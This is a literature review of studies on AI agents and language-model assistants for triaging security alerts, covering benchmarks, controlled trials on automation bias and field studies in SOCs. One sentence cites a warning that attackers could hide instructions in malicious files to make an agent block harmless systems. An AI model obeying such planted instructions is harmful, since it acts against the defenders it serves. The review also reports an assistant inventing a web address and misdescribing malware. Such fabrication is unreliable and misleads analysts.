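A benchmark can give a team good reason not to let an agent close alerts unread, for example if the agent misses 40% of the alerts from a noisy web scan. Benchmarks can also supply attacks, since real SOCs have too few for testing. A tester needs about 300 independent attacks without a miss to show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of attacks, far more than the supercomputing centre's 11. ALERT-BENCH's main sample has 225 attack alerts, but they aren't independent because they all come from one campaign.

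A passing score is harder to use because ALERT-BENCH leaves out the local knowledge that explains many harmless alerts, such as a maintenance schedule or a contract with security testers. Its attackers don't try to fool the agent, but *OpenSec* (2026) warns that attackers could hide instructions in malicious files to make an agent block harmless systems. Real cases can also lack a clear right answer. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts closed as harmless seven tickets that an AI companion had called malicious, and six of the seven were judgement calls.

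A team could get better evidence by running the agent on the team's own alert queue without letting it close anything, adding staged attacks of several kinds, and comparing the agent's verdicts with the analysts'. The team could then let the agent start closing alerts of the types on which it has caught real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues themselves present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

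An agent's miss rate is best compared with that of the analysts a team actually has. SIR-Bench cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks when short of time and information. If so, an agent that misses 3% could be safer than a hurried analyst. No analysts took the ALERT-BENCH test, so nobody knows whether they would have missed fewer than seven.

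## Experiments with people who triage alerts

Experiments with people can measure how often analysts miss attacks and whether a tool's advice changes that. The simplest experiments give no advice and vary only the alert queue.

### More false alarms, lower precision

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) used impossible-travel alerts like the payroll clerk's. Volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington played a junior analyst deciding whether to escalate each of 50 alerts. For each one, they saw the two cities, the number of successful and failed sign-ins from each, the type of internet provider and an estimate of how likely the user was to be on a VPN. A "security playbook" gave them typical travel times and some rules of thumb.

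The analysis covers 51 people. For 25 of them, half of the alerts were false alarms. The other 26 each had 43 false alarms and seven real attacks, so 86% of their alerts were false alarms. None of the participants knew what share of their alerts were false alarms, and none received feedback.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
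| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of alerts judged correctly | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alerts correctly, although Layman and Roden suggest that cutting false alarms to 50% would make analysts substantially more accurate. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. At its own error rates, the first group would have had a precision of about 31% on the second group's queue. Axelsson's arithmetic is therefore enough to explain the fall in precision, without assuming that false alarms made anyone's judgement worse. A queue with fewer false alarms would still save senior analysts a lot of wasted work.

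People in the 86% group took an average of 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 in the other group. False alarms may take longer to judge, but they would have to take about three times as long as real attacks to account for the whole difference. Layman and Roden suggest that people who rarely see a real attack are slower to learn what one looks like.

Mean recall was nine points lower in the 86% group, but the difference was not significant. Each person in that group had only seven attacks to find, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

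### When attacks are very rare

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) did find that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell logarithmically, dropping by about the same amount each time attacks became rarer by the same factor. Layman and Roden think their own result may differ because real alerts were still fairly common in their harder queue, at one in seven.

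Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it most in searches of images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. If one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, an analyst who reads 400 alerts a day would see an attack about once every 25 working days. No experiment described here made attacks nearly that rare.

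Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automation stops more attacks, people get worse at noticing the ones that remain. A triage tool makes attacks common among the alerts it flags and even rarer among those it clears, so people are likely to be worst at noticing attacks when they check the cleared alerts.

According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, even experienced, motivated analysts can start to get worse at spotting threats after less than 20 minutes of work.

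Training on a higher share of real attacks may help people triage alerts. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on alerts that were either 52% or 12% real, then judged a set that was 32% real. Those trained on the 52% set caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Adding known test cases to the live queue might also help, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this gave no better sensitivity than having two people check each case.

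### A trial of a phishing triage agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the effect of having an AI agent sort the queue before analysts triage it. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money), labels each one malicious or harmless, and writes a short explanation. In the study, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each triaged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

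Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The informed group (56) saw the emails the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right.
- The uninformed group (59) saw the emails in the same sorted order but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

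The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes to study how analysts respond to them. To create a missed attack, Bono relabelled a malicious email as harmless and gave it the explanation from a harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

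Every queue contained five attacks and 20 harmless emails, and the agent misclassified one of each. In the two sorted groups, the first five emails were therefore four attacks and one false alarm. The remaining 20 were 19 harmless emails and the attack the agent had supposedly missed.

### Most of the gain came from reading less

Bono calculated that informed analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. The calculation assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, as the product does, but no group in the trial worked this way. The informed analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono counted only their time and answers on the flagged ones.

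The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious, as in the collection. In Microsoft's internal tests on large samples, the agent's precision and recall were nearer 80%. With that accuracy, the gain is 5.0-fold, or 3.1-fold if the share of malicious emails is also changed to 20%. The 5.0-fold gain is probably the better one to report, because 11 malicious emails are too few to show that the agent is perfect. An agent that missed a fifth of attacks would still get all 11 right about 9% of the time.

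Bono ran the same calculation on the uninformed group and attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter, prioritised queue and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The queue's larger share isn't surprising, because a perfect filter would leave analysts only 11 of the 93 emails. That would make them about 8.5 times as productive if every email took the same time and their accuracy stayed the same. The gain would be larger if attacks were rarer.

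The gain almost disappears if analysts read the whole queue. The informed group took 50.5 minutes and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and both groups found about the same number of attacks. Sorting still puts attacks earlier in the queue, which helps when a fast response matters, but analysts save labour by not reading the cleared emails.

The paper labels its times as seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes. At 2.8 for each malicious email and 1.8 for each harmless one, a queue of 25 emails takes 50, which matches the published total. Nobody could check the evidence on that many emails in 50 seconds. The mistake doesn't affect the ratios.

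Bono also reports that informed analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, and concludes that they were using the agent to direct their attention. The order of the emails may explain part of the difference, because the informed group saw most of its malicious emails in the first five positions, when people are still getting used to a task. In Layman and Roden's experiment, people made decisions faster as they went along. Comparing the informed and uninformed groups would have removed this problem, since both saw the emails in the same order, but the paper doesn't give the uninformed group's times.

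### When the agent missed an attack

The biggest difference between the groups was on the attacks that the agent had called harmless:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Informed analysts who called it malicious | Control analysts who called it malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

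Informed analysts missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of the 56 informed analysts and 9 of the 52 in the control group missed the attack. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking.

But the informed analysts were also much better at leaving harmless emails alone. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell attacks from harmless emails from the willingness to call something an attack. It measures the ability as

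d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the emails that the agent had cleared, d′ is about 1.2 in the informed group and 1.3 in the control group. These are rough figures, but they suggest that the agent's verdict mostly made analysts less willing to flag anything, and only slightly worse at telling the two kinds of email apart.

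The pay scheme gave the analysts a reason not to disagree with the AI. They earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly clearing an email, so flagging an email was worthwhile only if it had more than a 1 in 5 chance of being an attack. Informed analysts had just learned that an email the AI cleared had a 1 in 20 chance, so they needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by almost five before flagging it was worthwhile. They also earned more for working quickly. Some of their agreement was therefore a sensible response to the trial's incentives, whereas in a SOC the threshold for reviewing an email would usually be far below 1 in 5.

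The prevalence effect may also account for some of the misses, because an informed analyst saw four attacks in the first five emails but only one in the next 20.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts on emails it flagged. Informed analysts accepted the agent's false alarms about as often as the control group raised them unaided (54% and 48%). But each analyst saw only one such email, so the true rate for informed analysts could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower to 25 points higher than the control group's. The trial provides good evidence of over-reliance on "harmless" verdicts but little evidence about "malicious" ones.

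### Whether to close the cleared emails unread

Bono argues that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts who know its verdict usually agree with it anyway. The rates above make it possible to work out what each arrangement would achieve on an average queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails:

| Arrangement | Emails read | Attacks found | False alarms raised |
|---|---|---|---|
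| No agent | 25 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Analysts see every verdict and read everything | 25 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Agent closes the emails it clears | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Analysts read everything, with "harmless" verdicts hidden | 25 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The last row is hypothetical. It assumes that analysts would treat the cleared emails as the control group did.

Automatic closure saves most of the work, but it lets more attacks through. Bono reports recall of 0.70 for closure with an 80%-accurate agent and 0.79 for the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, the difference shrinks to four points and isn't statistically significant. Bono concludes that the productivity gains don't reduce protection, but that is too strong. One of the trial's research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work. The best estimate falls outside that range, and the trial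 was too small to answer the question.

Informed review caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed. For each missed attack, analysts had to read 20 emails the agent had cleared, which took about 36 minutes. Since they caught only about half of these attacks, they read about 37 emails, spent about 67 minutes and raised about five new false alarms for each one they found. A team would probably accept that extra work to stop a successful phishing attack.

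The time analysts need to find each attack the agent missed rises quickly as the agent improves or attacks become rarer. If 11.8% of reported emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, about one in 37 of the emails it clears is an attack, and finding one takes about two hours. If recall is 98%, about one in 360 is an attack, and finding one takes 20 hours even if analysts still catch 54% of them. The case for closing emails automatically therefore depends mainly on how many attacks the agent misses, which a team has to measure on its own email.

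The invented errors probably make human review look more effective than it is. Each was an attack that the agent had in fact recognised, so it may have been fairly easy to spot. A real agent would presumably miss harder attacks, and people might miss those too. All the results also depend on the same 11 malicious emails, and a different set could give different rates.

### Hiding the verdict

Hiding the agent's verdict would prevent analysts from deferring to it. The control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, which suggests that this would help. But control analysts also called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. Among 20 cleared emails, they would find about 0.8 attacks and raise 6.7 false alarms, while informed analysts would find 0.5 attacks and raise 2.7 false alarms. Analysts find more attacks when the verdict is hidden, but much of the gain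 comes from flagging more emails overall.

The uninformed group would be a better test than the control group. Its analysts read the cleared emails at the same point as the informed analysts, after the same run of attacks, but didn't know about the agent. If they missed about 17% of the attacks among the cleared emails, the verdict caused the informed group's misses; if they missed closer to 46%, the sorting did. Bono doesn't report their error rates, even in the appendix, which gives only their experience levels and the screen they used. Microsoft presumably still has the analysts' answers, so it could settle the question without a new experiment.

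A team could have analysts review a random sample of closed emails without showing them the agent's verdict. That would catch few attacks directly, but it would give a less biased estimate of how many the agent misses.

### Assistants that explain and summarise

Other trials have tested assistants that help with an investigation rather than sort a queue. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave 147 security professionals and 149 novices four tasks based on two simulated attacks. Half of each group could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams.

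Professionals with Copilot scored 9.7 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions and those without it scored 9.1, an improvement of 7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions about what the attackers' scripts did. With Copilot, novices' scores improved by 35%, from 7.2 to 9.7, the same score as professionals with Copilot. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, Edelman and colleagues estimate that professionals with Copilot were about 23% faster overall.

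Professionals using Copilot took 26% longer on one of the four tasks, which was to answer questions about how to respond to the attack. This was possibly because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a one-page summary of the trial, gives the time savings on the other three tasks but omits this slowdown.

Professionals with Copilot also included 49% more key facts in their summaries. However, they could paste in Copilot's text, and the language model that graded the summaries did not check for unsupported claims. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only about five minutes sooner than novices without it. Some of the novices without Copilot had probably given up, so the true saving may be larger than five minutes, but users' impressions are a poor measure of it.

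Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, looked for unsupported claims. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, summarise 50 real incidents at Google, and 15 of the company's analysts compared the results with summaries that colleagues had written at the time. The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and included something inaccurate in 42%. They pointed out mistakes in the human summaries in only 4% of cases.

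Analysts then edited the model's drafts, correcting at least one factual error in 59% of them. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. Editing took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The 77% doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because the original authors wrote their summaries at the end of a live investigation, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors had time set aside. Participants also wrote some summaries from scratch during the study, and those would have made a fairer comparison. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge the difference in time pressure. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but people may be less likely to notice mistakes when they are rare.

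One analyst valued writing summaries because it let them check that the investigation had answered every question. An assistant that writes the first draft could remove that check without anyone noticing.

### When people changed their minds

Some experiments record people's own answers before showing them the advice. This can reveal whether a particular analyst changed a right answer to a wrong one, which comparing groups, as Bono did, can't. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) counted how often non-experts changed their minds while working with a language model. In one task, 34 people judged whether emails were phishing. In the other, 24 people with a computer-science background judged whether samples of network traffic were intrusions.

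| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Assistant alone | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Phishing | Person alone | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Phishing | Person with assistant | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Intrusion | Assistant alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Intrusion | Person alone | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Intrusion | Person with assistant | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On both tasks, people working with the assistant had a higher F1 than people alone or the assistant alone. Across the two tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers and abandoned eight right ones by following the assistant. They also kept a wrong answer 14 times when the assistant was right, so ignoring good advice caused more errors in this experiment than following bad advice did.

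The experiment was small, with three emails or two traffic samples per person in each condition. The assistant's scores come from six emails and four samples. Everyone did the intrusion task alone first, so some of the improvement on that task could be due to practice.

In the phishing task, a definite verdict from the assistant, such as "This is a phishing email", made the odds of participants following its advice about 4.8 times as high. Tariq and colleagues note that this could amplify errors when the assistant was wrong. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a similar pattern among master's students with a language model, who did better on routine tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones.

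People can also distrust advice just because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) showed 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and attributed each recommendation to either a human expert or an AI. The students tended to disagree more with recommendations they thought came from an AI. This is the opposite of automation bias, although these students apparently had only a label, while Bono's analysts had an accuracy figure for the agent. Teams therefore can't correct for over-reliance on AI as if it were a fixed habit.

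### Confidence shown for each case

Bono's informed analysts had one accuracy figure for all "malicious" verdicts and another for all "harmless" ones. Every email with a "harmless" verdict came with the same 95%, so analysts couldn't use the figure to decide which of the 20 deserved a closer look. A confidence score for each email might have helped them choose. No security experiment seems to have tested this directly by showing analysts the same alerts with different confidence scores.

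The nearest is by Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to triage 16 simulated alerts each. Every alert came with an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation:

| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
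|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars and colours | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Confidence alone did worst, and 42% of participants said they had glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. It did much better when people could also open a written reason, perhaps because a number shows how sure the model is but gives an analyst nothing to check. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether a confidence bar is better than nothing. It also didn't vary how well the confidence matched the truth. Rajhans rightly calls the resulting design advice preliminary, as each person saw only four alerts of each kind.

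Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted more recommendations when the tool used assertive language, and they moved towards automatic acceptance sooner when most of its recommendations were confident. Malamas and Koutras also report that people who received a misleading recommendation early on remained sceptical even after the tool improved. But everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved the same way for all of them, so it isn't clear how only some people could have received an early misleading recommendation, though it may be that only some noticed it.

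Phishing researchers have varied the accuracy of a warning tool as a whole. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment with 438 undergraduates in which the accuracy of a warning system affected their decisions more than the number or source of the reports behind a warning. This finding is useful for choosing a tool, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between two alerts from the same tool.

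### Evidence from puzzles and medicine

Outside security, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's confidence case by case. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, they saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time, while people in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

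Fregosi and colleagues call the confidence "calibrated" when it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On those puzzles, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the confidence was low for right advice or high for wrong advice, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

This is an unusual use of "calibration", since even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. The experiment is closer to a test of ranking quality. Any real tool's confidence is helpful in some cases and misleading in others, so its net benefit depends on the proportion of each. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may account for some of the difference.

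Misleading confidence made people more likely to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated one index for abandoning a right answer after wrong advice and another for rejecting right advice after a wrong answer. On each index, a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the correct response. With misleading confidence, the first index rose from 0.14 to 0.46 and the second from 0.54 to 6.29, so people who had first answered wrongly mostly rejected right advice when it came with low confidence. In a SOC, an analyst might dismiss a real attack because the tool flagged it with low confidence, and a team that worries only about overconfident tools would overlook this risk.

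To direct attention, confidence also has to change where people spend their time. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found this effect in breast-cancer diagnosis. When the AI showed low confidence, people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to reach a diagnosis. A SOC would want analysts to treat doubtful alerts the same way, as long as those are the alerts the model gets wrong. In the Android malware tests, most errors were outside the review queue, so analysts who followed the confidence display perfectly would still have passed over those errors.

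Warning people about bad confidence scores is only a partial remedy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), telling participants how well an AI's confidence matched its accuracy reduced their trust in an overconfident AI, but also in an underconfident one, whose predictions were more accurate than its confidence implied.

A security experiment could give two groups of analysts the same alerts and verdicts, showing one group the model's real confidence scores and the other the same scores shuffled among the alerts. Any difference between the groups would then come from the information in the scores, not the presence of a number. If each analyst saw a single missed attack, as in Bono's trial, detecting a fall in the miss rate from 46% to 30% would take about 140 people in each group, more than twice as many as Bono had.

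## Field studies of AI assistance in working security teams

In an experiment, researchers choose the alerts and give everyone the tool. Analysts at work can ignore a tool, so field studies are better evidence of what analysts find useful. But field studies are usually much weaker evidence of whether a tool helps catch attacks, because a working team seldom finds out which of the alerts it closed were real attacks.

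### An AI companion in a university SOC

The most detailed of these studies is *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, which covers 14 months at the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as first-line analysts and built a triage agent, the Companion, around the tasks they were doing themselves. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who could use it on any ticket or not at all. (A ticket is the SOC's record of an alert and of what the analyst decided.)

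Analysts at this SOC spent much of each shift copying values from one system into the next, and the Companion took over this work. For example, when an alert reports that a campus computer has contacted a suspicious outside address, the Companion looks up the address's reputation, then searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it. It uses network records to find which device held that internal address at the time, and a device register to find the owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, a recommended action and the evidence.

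The system's tools were all read-only, so it could not close a ticket or disable an account, and an investigation that went wrong wasted only time. The language model, usually the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash, ran on a machine inside the SOC, which kept names and internal addresses off other companies' servers. The analyst could edit the draft, discard it or ask for more evidence before closing the ticket.

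### What analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Six analysts handled these tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of them. Analysts reused the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), including 35 where they used all of it. They agreed with the verdict on only 72 (67%). The published counts are enough to work out where they disagreed:

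| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts made 34 verdicts less serious and only two more serious. They also deleted the recommended action on about half of the tickets that the Companion had labeled uncertain or malicious, but often kept nearly all the rest of the draft. They seem to have valued its research more than its judgments.

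The 91% is therefore a measure of usefulness, and it is poor evidence of accuracy. If an analyst doesn't notice a mistake and copies it into the report, the mistake counts as reuse. Reuse can also rise when the investigation is no better. During the trial, the researchers wrote a second set of default instructions that changed only the layout of the report. On the 15 tickets that used it, the median similarity between draft and final report was 94%, compared with 70% on the 38 tickets that used the original. (Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses.)

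The researchers did not measure missed attacks. That would have required independent analysts to reinvestigate the tickets, which the researchers suggest as a next step. The 38 tickets that the Companion called benign would be the ones to check, since analysts agreed with every one. Their agreement is not strong evidence that the verdicts were right, because analysts in Bono's phishing trial often accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict. The 38 tickets may still all have been harmless, which is fairly likely when attacks are rare.

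The Companion's "uncertain" verdict works as a crude confidence score. Analysts changed 28 of the 40 uncertain verdicts, compared with 8 of the 30 malicious ones and none of the benign ones. This difference may overstate how useful the score was, because an analyst closing a ticket will usually want to settle the question, so many of the uncertain verdicts were likely to change whatever the evidence.

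Nearly all of those 26 tickets changed to benign, and 15 of them came from a single detection rule. The rule fires on a type of Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the Companion had no tool for finding this out. In these cases, its uncertainty reflected a gap in its local knowledge. Adding that knowledge to its instructions might have saved analysts most of the 15 decisions.

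### Why screenshots mattered

The first version of the Companion presented its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only three of the tickets in the study. The researchers then changed the Companion to capture a screenshot of the page behind each search, as analysts already did for their own reports. Over the last four weeks of the record, analysts used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

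The researchers conclude that people adopt output they can check quickly. This is plausible, because the language model might invent the text it writes, whereas a separate program takes the screenshots. Analysts also kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets. But three tickets are too few for a before-and-after comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. By the later tickets, analysts had also had more time to get used to the tool and had learned to write their own instructions for it.

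A screenshot also confirms only that a search returned a certain result. One alert linked to a report on known malware as background to the detection rule. The Companion looked up that malware and described it as though it had been found on the university's machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. A screenshot would have shown a real lookup, but not that the Companion had misinterpreted it. Similarly, a screenshot of an empty search can't show whether the agent searched for the right username.

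On another ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. The researchers take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed alert, but analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

### How much time the Companion saved

The three heaviest users thought that the Companion saved them a good deal of time, and the researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. They had exact times only for tickets on which analysts used the Companion. For work by hand, they relied on what each analyst had estimated before the trial:

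| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Estimated time by hand | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The estimates of time saved are weak evidence. In the Copilot trial, novices greatly overestimated how much time the assistant had saved them. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and if they chose the simpler ones, a comparison with their usual time would overstate the savings. A5's figures are also hard to reconcile. A saving of 10 minutes on a 20.6-minute ticket implies it would have taken about 31 minutes by hand, slightly more than A5's upper estimate for a complex ticket.

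A bias in the opposite direction is that the measured times overstate how long analysts worked on tickets, because the clock kept running while an analyst dealt with another alert or went home for the night. The Companion may well have saved time, but how much is uncertain. The SOC could measure the saving by offering the Companion on a random half of tickets and recording when analysts start and finish work on every ticket.

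### What analysts ask a language model

The university analysts tended to keep the evidence and decide for themselves, which resembles an earlier finding from a commercial SOC. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts volunteered for the trial and could use the model however they liked.

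About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a line of code found on a customer's machine would do. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves, and recommend that tools show evidence first and leave out the verdict.

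A simpler explanation for the 4% may be that analysts avoided asking GPT-4 for verdicts because it usually lacked the facts to judge an alert. It had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could still explain a command without knowing whose machine had run it. The Companion had access to the logs and gave a verdict every time, and analysts accepted two-thirds of its verdicts.

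Analysts could also receive a judgement without asking for one. When asked to explain a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who asks what a command does and is told that it attempts to log in without a password can more or less infer the model's verdict. The share of queries that request a verdict is therefore a poor measure of how much the model influences decisions.

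Use of the tool grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, but 11 of the 45 analysts accounted for most of the increase. One analyst sent about 600 queries. Thirteen analysts stopped using the tool within two months, a few of them just after a problem. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Others kept using it after errors, presumably because it was useful to them for something else.

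Singh and colleagues studied what analysts asked GPT-4 and did not systematically assess its replies. They had no data on the accuracy of its answers, the speed of triage or missed attacks. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a follow-up with two years of data will compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. This should show whether analysts keep using the model after the novelty wears off, but researchers would need data on the outcomes of investigations to tell whether it improves decisions.

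### Tools built alongside the analysts

At eSentire, analysts had to find their own uses for a general chatbot. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build tools for particular jobs. Two doctoral students spent six months working remotely with a multinational company's security team. With the analysts, they developed three language-model tools: one to write database searches, one to draft reports on the cause of an incident, and one to find machines that had stopped reporting to the company's monitoring system.

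The first version of the search tool failed because it filled searches with generic or invented values. Analysts had to correct these before running a search, which disrupted the work the tool was meant to speed up. The tool made these errors because it had learned mainly from examples on a vendor's website and had no separate place for the details of an alert. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute searches from their own investigations. Analysts then reported using the tool more.

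The tool for finding machines needed permission to query internal systems by itself, which the company's AI governance team had not granted by the end of the study. Analysts continued to use the tool by hand, so they still did much of the repetitive work.

Hahn and colleagues found that analysts treated the output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect the output quickly, whether the tool gave consistent answers, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. This fits the university's experience with screenshots.

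The study reports "sustained adoption", but it relies on interviews and field notes and gives no count of how often anyone used the tools. One analyst said the incident-report tool saved a lot of time and had become a regular starting point. Another used the tools only when needed. The researchers were also assessing their own work among people they had spent months getting to know. None of the tools decided whether to close an alert, and the study did not test whether they led anyone to miss an attack.

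### An explanation tool that few analysts opened

Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier tool as an example of what happens when a product doesn't suit its intended users. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues reported on a team of 11 analysts who already used a classifier to detect malicious files. The new tool explained each verdict with a bar chart of the ten features that had influenced it most, with red bars for features that suggested malware and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file.

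The researchers recorded what analysts clicked on for 36 days before the launch and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine events before the launch and the new one in two of the eight events after it.

The explanations were easy to overlook because they were in a separate file-scanning program, inside a menu that analysts had to expand, while analysts did most of their work in an incident-tracking system. Some had also missed the training session. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues think the larger problem was the assumption that analysts would want to know why one of several detectors had flagged a file. Analysts wanted to know whether the file was dangerous, and they could often find that out from the file itself or from other tools,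 so working out the detector's reasons was extra work. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" probably made the explanations harder to understand.

The paper also states that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, and later work repeats this, but there are far too few data to tell. Analysts opened an explanation in only four events, two with each tool. In three they agreed with the classifier, which doesn't show that they were right, because the analysts and the classifier may both have been wrong. In the fourth, the classifier's verdict was "uncertain". The researchers did not analyse the 2,817 alerts that analysts had not promoted, where most missed attacks would be.

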